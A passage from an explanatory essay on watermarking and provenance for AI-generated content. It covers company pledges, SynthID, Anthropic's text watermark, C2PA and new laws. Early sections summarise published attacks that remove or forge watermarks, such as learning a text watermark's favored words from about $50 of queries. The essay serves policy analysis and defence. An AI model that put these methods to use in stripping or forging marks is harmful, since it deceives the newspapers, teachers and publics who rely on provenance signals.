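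SynthID's text watermark, which chooses words through a tournament with several layers, also has a reported weakness. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang prove that one of the watermark's scoring methods becomes vulnerable as the number of layers grows. They report an attack that uses this to break the watermark completely, without inside access to the system.

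Audio watermarks have been no harder to remove. *SweepMark* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed four kinds of watermark from recorded speech, with average success rates of 92% and 96% on two collections of recordings. Speech recognition software could still recognize most of the words. *HarmonicAttack* (2025) reports success rates of up to 100%, using a removal model that also worked on watermarks absent from its training data.

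### Forgery

A forger has to learn enough about a watermark to reproduce it. Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that this is possible for text without the key or access to a watermark reader. They collected a marked model's answers to many prompts and compared them with ordinary text. If a word followed certain other words much more often in the marked answers, it was probably on the watermark's favored list after those words. They then had a different model favor the same words.

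The queries cost less than $50, and more than 80% of the forged texts passed as watermarked. After paying once, an attacker could forge as many texts as they liked, including harmful ones that would seem to come from the company's model. If the watermark also identifies the user, a forger could frame a particular customer.

The same knowledge helps with removal, since an attacker can avoid the favored words. On long texts, an ordinary paraphrasing tool almost never removed the watermark of the scheme that researchers had considered most promising. With the learned rules, the tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. Keeping the key secret is therefore necessary but not sufficient to secure this kind of scheme.

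Kirchenbauer and colleagues had foreseen that attackers might learn the lists by counting words. They suggested making each split depend on several preceding words, which gives the attacker more combinations to learn. But if five words determine each split, changing one word disturbs the next five splits, which makes the mark easier to remove. They also suggested switching at random between several keys.

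Research on both attacks and defenses has continued. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025) covers defenses against both removal and forgery. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) tests a newer way of learning watermarks from 10,000 marked texts. In several of its tests, a detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts caught 3% or less of the marked ones after the removal attack, which is barely better than guessing.

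Forging an image mark can be simpler. Saberi and colleagues used watermarking systems to mark an image of pure noise, then blended that image faintly into real photographs. Watermark detectors wrongly identified the photographs as marked. The evidence on SynthID is less clear. In April 2026 a software developer claimed to have worked out how to remove its mark from images and insert it into others. Google denied the claim, and Weatherbed's answer in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* was "Kind of, but not really."

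Forging watermarks makes a detector's flags less reliable than removing them does. Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 images, 100 of which came from a generator that watermarks its output. Its detector correctly flags 90 of those and wrongly flags one of the 900 real photographs, so 90 of its 91 flags are right. If people remove the watermark from half of the AI images, the detector flags only 45 of them, but 45 of its 46 flags are still right. If people instead forge the watermark on 45 of the real photographs, only 90 of its 136 flags are right. The editor can then no longer rely on a flag, and forgers would probably choose the photographs that matter most.

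Detectors can mislabel real pictures as AI-generated even when nobody has forged a watermark. In October 2026 the British fact-checking organization Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's SynthID detector had labeled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI. The people who posted the images denied this. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

### Raising the cost of evasion

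Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and that they concentrated on making the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they could. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) proposes that evading the mark should take about as much effort as producing the text without the marked model. This standard makes Farid's comparison with a front-door lock more precise.

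A student who has to rewrite much of an essay is close to that standard, unless a good unmarked chatbot can do the rewriting. Kirchenbauer and colleagues answered in 2023 that someone with an equally strong unmarked model would have no reason to use the marked one. That is true, but it means that how hard a watermark is to evade depends on how good the unmarked models are, and open-weight models have improved greatly since then.

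Attacks also become easier to carry out once somebody has developed them, as the ETH Zurich forgeries and the fast version of MarkNull show. The argument that watermarks make evasion harder works best for people who aren't trying to evade anything. Zhang and colleagues accept that even a weak watermark can help developers keep AI output out of training data and make cheating less convenient, though it "will not foil a determined attacker".

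## The companies' pledge: what was built, what became law and what it does about misinformation

A watermark covers only the AI systems whose operators add one, so watermarking depended heavily on whether the seven companies would keep their promise. In Scientific American, Leffer quoted their promise of "robust technical mechanisms" to tell users when AI had made something, with watermarking as an example. The promise was one of eight commitments on managing AI's risks.

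The full pledge that the White House published was narrower than this summary, covering only audio and visual content. It left out text, which Farid had told Leffer was the hardest medium to watermark. Leffer did not mention the restriction, so readers would probably assume that the companies had promised to mark their chatbots' writing.

The pledge also had no deadline. The companies had to mark only the output of systems they introduced after developing a watermark, so a company could spend years developing one without breaking the pledge. The companies could use provenance metadata instead of a watermark.

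### Did the companies keep the promise?

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, was more hopeful than Leffer about leaving the job to the companies. Ng (2023), in *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!*, called most of the commitments vague but this one "concrete and actionable". An AI company can lose customers by marking its output. A business that writes its advertising with a language model may not want readers to know, and may fear that search engines will rank marked pages lower. Such customers can go elsewhere if only one AI company marks its output, so a joint promise reduces the risk of losing them.

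Ng's examples were about text, though, which the pledge did not cover. Companies that watermarked text do seem to have risked losing users. In August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a text watermark but not released it. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users had said they would use the chatbot less if it added watermarks and a rival did not.

Ng proposed checking after three or six months whether each company had a robust watermark, one that was easy to get around, or none. Google released a test version of SynthID for images in August 2023, and Amazon and Meta added invisible watermarks to image generators later that year. OpenAI began attaching provenance metadata to its images in early 2024 but did not adopt SynthID until May 2026, almost three years after the pledge. Anthropic had nothing to mark in 2023 because Claude produced only text.

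*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) is a broader audit that scored the original seven companies and nine later signatories on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. These scores cover all eight commitments, so a company could score well overall despite a weak record on marking AI-generated content.

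The companies built the technology, as Ng expected. But they were slow, and the pledge gave nobody the power to hurry them, which supports Leffer's distrust.

### A shared watermark for images and sound

Leffer had predicted that getting every company to share one protocol would be a struggle. For most of the next three years, each company used its own system. InfoQ (2026) reported in May that Nvidia, OpenAI, Kakao (a South Korean internet company) and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs had adopted SynthID. Nvidia planned to use it in Cosmos, its family of video-generating models.

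The shared watermark did not at first come with a shared checking tool. OpenAI released a public checker at the same time, but it covered only images from OpenAI's own products, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. Google's Gemini app recognized only Google's marks. Someone with a suspicious picture had to try both, and could still miss a mark from a third company.

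Google announced a separate website, SynthID Detector, in May 2025 (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*), but for over a year only selected testers could use it. It opened to everyone on October 7, 2026, the date of Google's announcement (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The site checks images, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon" (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). It does not check text.

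The amount of marked content has grown quickly. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* put the total at over 20 billion pieces in November 2025. By May 19, 2026, it had passed 100 billion images and videos, and gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) puts it at 180 billion in October. That is an increase of about 570 million items a day between May and October. Rijo's *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026) reports about a million verification requests a day, so people rarely check any given item.

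A public watermark reader can also help attackers, as Leffer had pointed out, so Google restricts how people use its site. Users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account and can make only a limited number of checks a day. The terms forbid bulk checking by software. These limits should slow an attacker who alters an image step by step and checks it after each change, but they also make the site less useful to a newspaper that wants to screen thousands of pictures. Simons objected to the sign-in rule because people without an account at one of these companies cannot check a file.

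A "not detected" result is weak evidence of where a file came from. According to Rijo's summary of the site's explanation, an AI-made file might get this result because its generator doesn't use SynthID or because heavy editing damaged the mark. Suppose a landlord suspects that a tenant used AI to make a photograph of water damage. The landlord has good reason to ask questions if the site finds a watermark, but if it finds none, the photograph could be real or could come from a generator made by a company outside the scheme.

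A shared watermark also gives attackers a common target. When each company had its own mark, an attack that removed one might fail on the others. Now an attack on SynthID such as MarkNull, which Cao and colleagues tested on 20 images, could work on several companies' output, unless their versions of the watermark differ enough to stop it.

### Anthropic's watermark for text

Text had no comparable system until the summer of 2026. In August, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark everything they write. Hayashi (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet ITmedia that the first two, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, came out on September 1 with the watermark active. Anthropic has since extended it to many older models. OpenAI announced on October 5 that it was expanding its provenance work to text in the EU.

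Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's text method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), but it is not the common protocol Leffer had in mind. Anthropic has its own key, so its detector cannot recognize text from another company's model. A teacher checking an essay against every major chatbot would need access to a separate detector for each one.

Most teachers cannot yet check even for Claude's mark. Anthropic offers its text reader only in a private preview to approved organizations, including regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organizations, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. A school could apply for access, but a parent or a small employer would probably not qualify.

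A positive result also means less for text than for most images, because people often use chatbots to improve their own writing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate a press release could put an AI signature on a document that a person wrote. The risk is much greater for translation, because Claude chooses every word and the result carries the full watermark. If Claude only corrects the grammar, the mark can appear only in the corrections, and Anthropic expects that there will often be too few of them for the mark to be detected.

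This matters for students writing in a second language. A student who writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it would hand in watermarked English, although the ideas and structure are the student's own. The watermark would correctly identify Claude as the source of the English text, but whether the student cheated would depend on the school's rules.

For six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable, even in text no one has rewritten, if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. The newest models do not have this exception.

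Anthropic's decision also revived the worry about losing customers. A TechRadar headline quoted a prediction that Claude was "about to start hemorrhaging customers". But Anthropic was complying with an EU law that also applies to its competitors, and about 190 organizations had signed the code of practice on how to follow it. Customers have less reason to leave when the other large companies have to mark their text too, which is the effect Ng hoped the pledge would have.

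### Open-weight models

Those customers can still switch to an open-weight model. Ng thought watermarking would be very difficult to enforce in such systems because users can turn it off. The software in the original release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, added the watermark after the model had made the picture, and a user could skip that step by deleting a line of code.

Farid suggested marking the training data to remove this weakness. If a model learned to reproduce the mark, there would be no separate watermarking step to delete. But he noted that unmarked models were already in circulation.

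*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li, Liang and Hashimoto, 2023) found that language models trained on watermarked text learned to produce the watermark themselves, but lost it when trained further on ordinary text. People routinely retrain open-weight models for their own purposes, so they could remove the watermark without trying to.

Farid's objection still holds in 2026. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* notes that many open-source models produce unmarked content. Open models have also improved since 2023, so using one to avoid watermarks now means giving up less quality.

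### Provenance metadata and the "ledger"

A camera can use C2PA, the standard Farid recommended, to certify a real photograph. The camera records when and how it took the picture and calculates a hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the picture. It then signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Checking software recalculates the hash, compares it with the signed one and checks whether the signature belongs to a trusted company. If a photographer later crops the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a second signed record that refers to the first.

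In Scientific American, Leffer wrote that C2PA's guidelines call for "a ledger system that keeps tabs on every piece of AI-generated ...". The standard has no such ledger. Each record is normally stored inside the file it describes, and companies choose which files get one. Leffer may have been thinking of the chain of records within a file, which works somewhat like a ledger of edits.

The difference matters when a file loses its record, which happens easily. Anthropic lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the causes. With a central ledger, an editor could still look up the image's history, but under C2PA the editor usually finds nothing. The standard does let companies store a copy of the record online and add a watermark that points to it, which is one reason to use C2PA and watermarks together.

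Social media sites have often failed to show these records. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's AI generator Sora, with its C2PA metadata, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The test used only one video, but Sora is well known and the platforms could have read its metadata.

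Leffer gave the example of a phone that certifies every picture it takes. Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, now does this by attaching C2PA records to photographs taken with its camera app. These records are only as trustworthy as the devices that sign them, and a forged record, like a forged watermark, does more harm than a missing one. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its C2PA certificates after a user found a way to make one of its cameras sign an image it had not authentically captured.

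### From an executive order to binding law

When Leffer wrote about the pledge, no American law required companies to mark AI content. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, added no such requirement but gave the Department of Commerce eight months to identify best practices for labeling such content. In her Scientific American article on the order, Leffer reported that no established, robust method existed. Ho, the Stanford law professor, called watermarking a central example of a "considerable mismatch between what policymakers expect and what is technically feasible".

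Ho also doubted that agencies would do everything the order demanded, because he had found that they had verifiably carried out fewer than half of the actions in earlier AI orders. The department did follow through on labeling. Its standards agency, NIST, published a draft of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* in April 2024 and the final version that November. The report reviewed watermarks, metadata and detectors and recommended no single one as the solution, which agrees with what experts had told Leffer. Leffer had also warned that a later president could easily reverse an executive order, and President Trump revoked this one on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

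Binding rules came from the European Union and California instead. In her August 2023 article, Leffer referred to "recently passed" EU regulations. She probably meant the AI Act, but the European Parliament's vote of June 14, 2023 only approved the Parliament's negotiating position and did not make the act law. She may instead have meant the Digital Services Act, which the EU had adopted in 2022. That law lists marking deepfakes among several measures that the largest platforms can take against risks, but it puts no duty on the companies that make AI generators.

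The AI Act became law in 2024, and its marking rules have applied since August 2, 2026, with a transition period for systems already on the market. Companies that provide generative AI must mark their systems' audio, images, video and text in a way that software can detect. Their methods must be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible". This wording partly answers Ho's objection, because companies don't have to use a watermark that nobody knows how to build. It also leaves unclear how weak a mark they can use.

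People and businesses that publish AI content have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the duty does not apply to text if a person has genuinely reviewed it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper that carefully edits an AI-written article and takes legal responsibility for it therefore does not have to tell its readers that AI wrote it.

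California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week of August 2026. It requires companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for checking them. Like the 2023 pledge, it does not cover text.

From January 1, 2027, California will also require large platforms to show users the provenance data in uploaded files and forbid the platforms from knowingly removing it. This addresses the failure The Washington Post found. From the same day, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer generators that lack the required disclosures. That could reduce the supply of unmarked open-weight models, but it will not affect the copies people already have.

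### Would marking reduce misinformation?

Two researchers in Leffer's article doubted that any marking technology could solve the problem of misinformation. Zou pointed out that people could already fake photographs with Photoshop and that film studios have long made convincing footage of things that never happened. In Zou's view, generative AI has only increased the scale. Weber-Wulff said that "we can't solve social issues with technology, full stop," and concluded that people need to learn to judge the source and context of what they see.

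The history is correct, but the argument understates the importance of the increase in scale. Forging a picture in Photoshop took skill and hours of work, which limited how many fakes reached the public. Technology that makes some fakes easier to recognize could help even if it does nothing about why people make or believe them.

Whether it helps depends on how people respond to labels. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The arguments shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no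 significant effect on how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the argument was or whether they intended to share it.

This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because an argument for paying student athletes can be good whoever wrote it, so the participants had no strong reason to dismiss it. A video of a politician taking a bribe, by contrast, is evidence only if the event happened. But labels may not be enough there either. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, even after a specific warning that the video was fake.

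Labels also cannot work if nobody applies them. By October 11, 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos from the American midterm campaigns that were made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose it, Fortune reported that month in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Many campaigns could easily have added a line of text to their videos but chose not to, which supports Weber-Wulff's view that the problem is largely social. It also strengthens the case for watermarks, because a journalist can find one in an undisclosed AI video if the campaign used a generator that adds them and did not remove it.

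Leffer was also concerned that people would dismiss real recordings as fake, as Tesla's lawyers tried to do with a recording of Musk's remarks from 2016. The judge called their argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about the recording. Musk had made some of the remarks in front of witnesses at a conference, so settling the matter didn't require a watermark or metadata.

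The tactic can work better on voters than it did on the judge. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians gained support by falsely calling stories about their real scandals misinformation when participants had read about the scandal, but the claim had little effect when participants had seen it on video. The researchers collected the data between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could generate a realistic video from a sentence of text, so voters may now be more willing to believe a politician who calls a real video fake.
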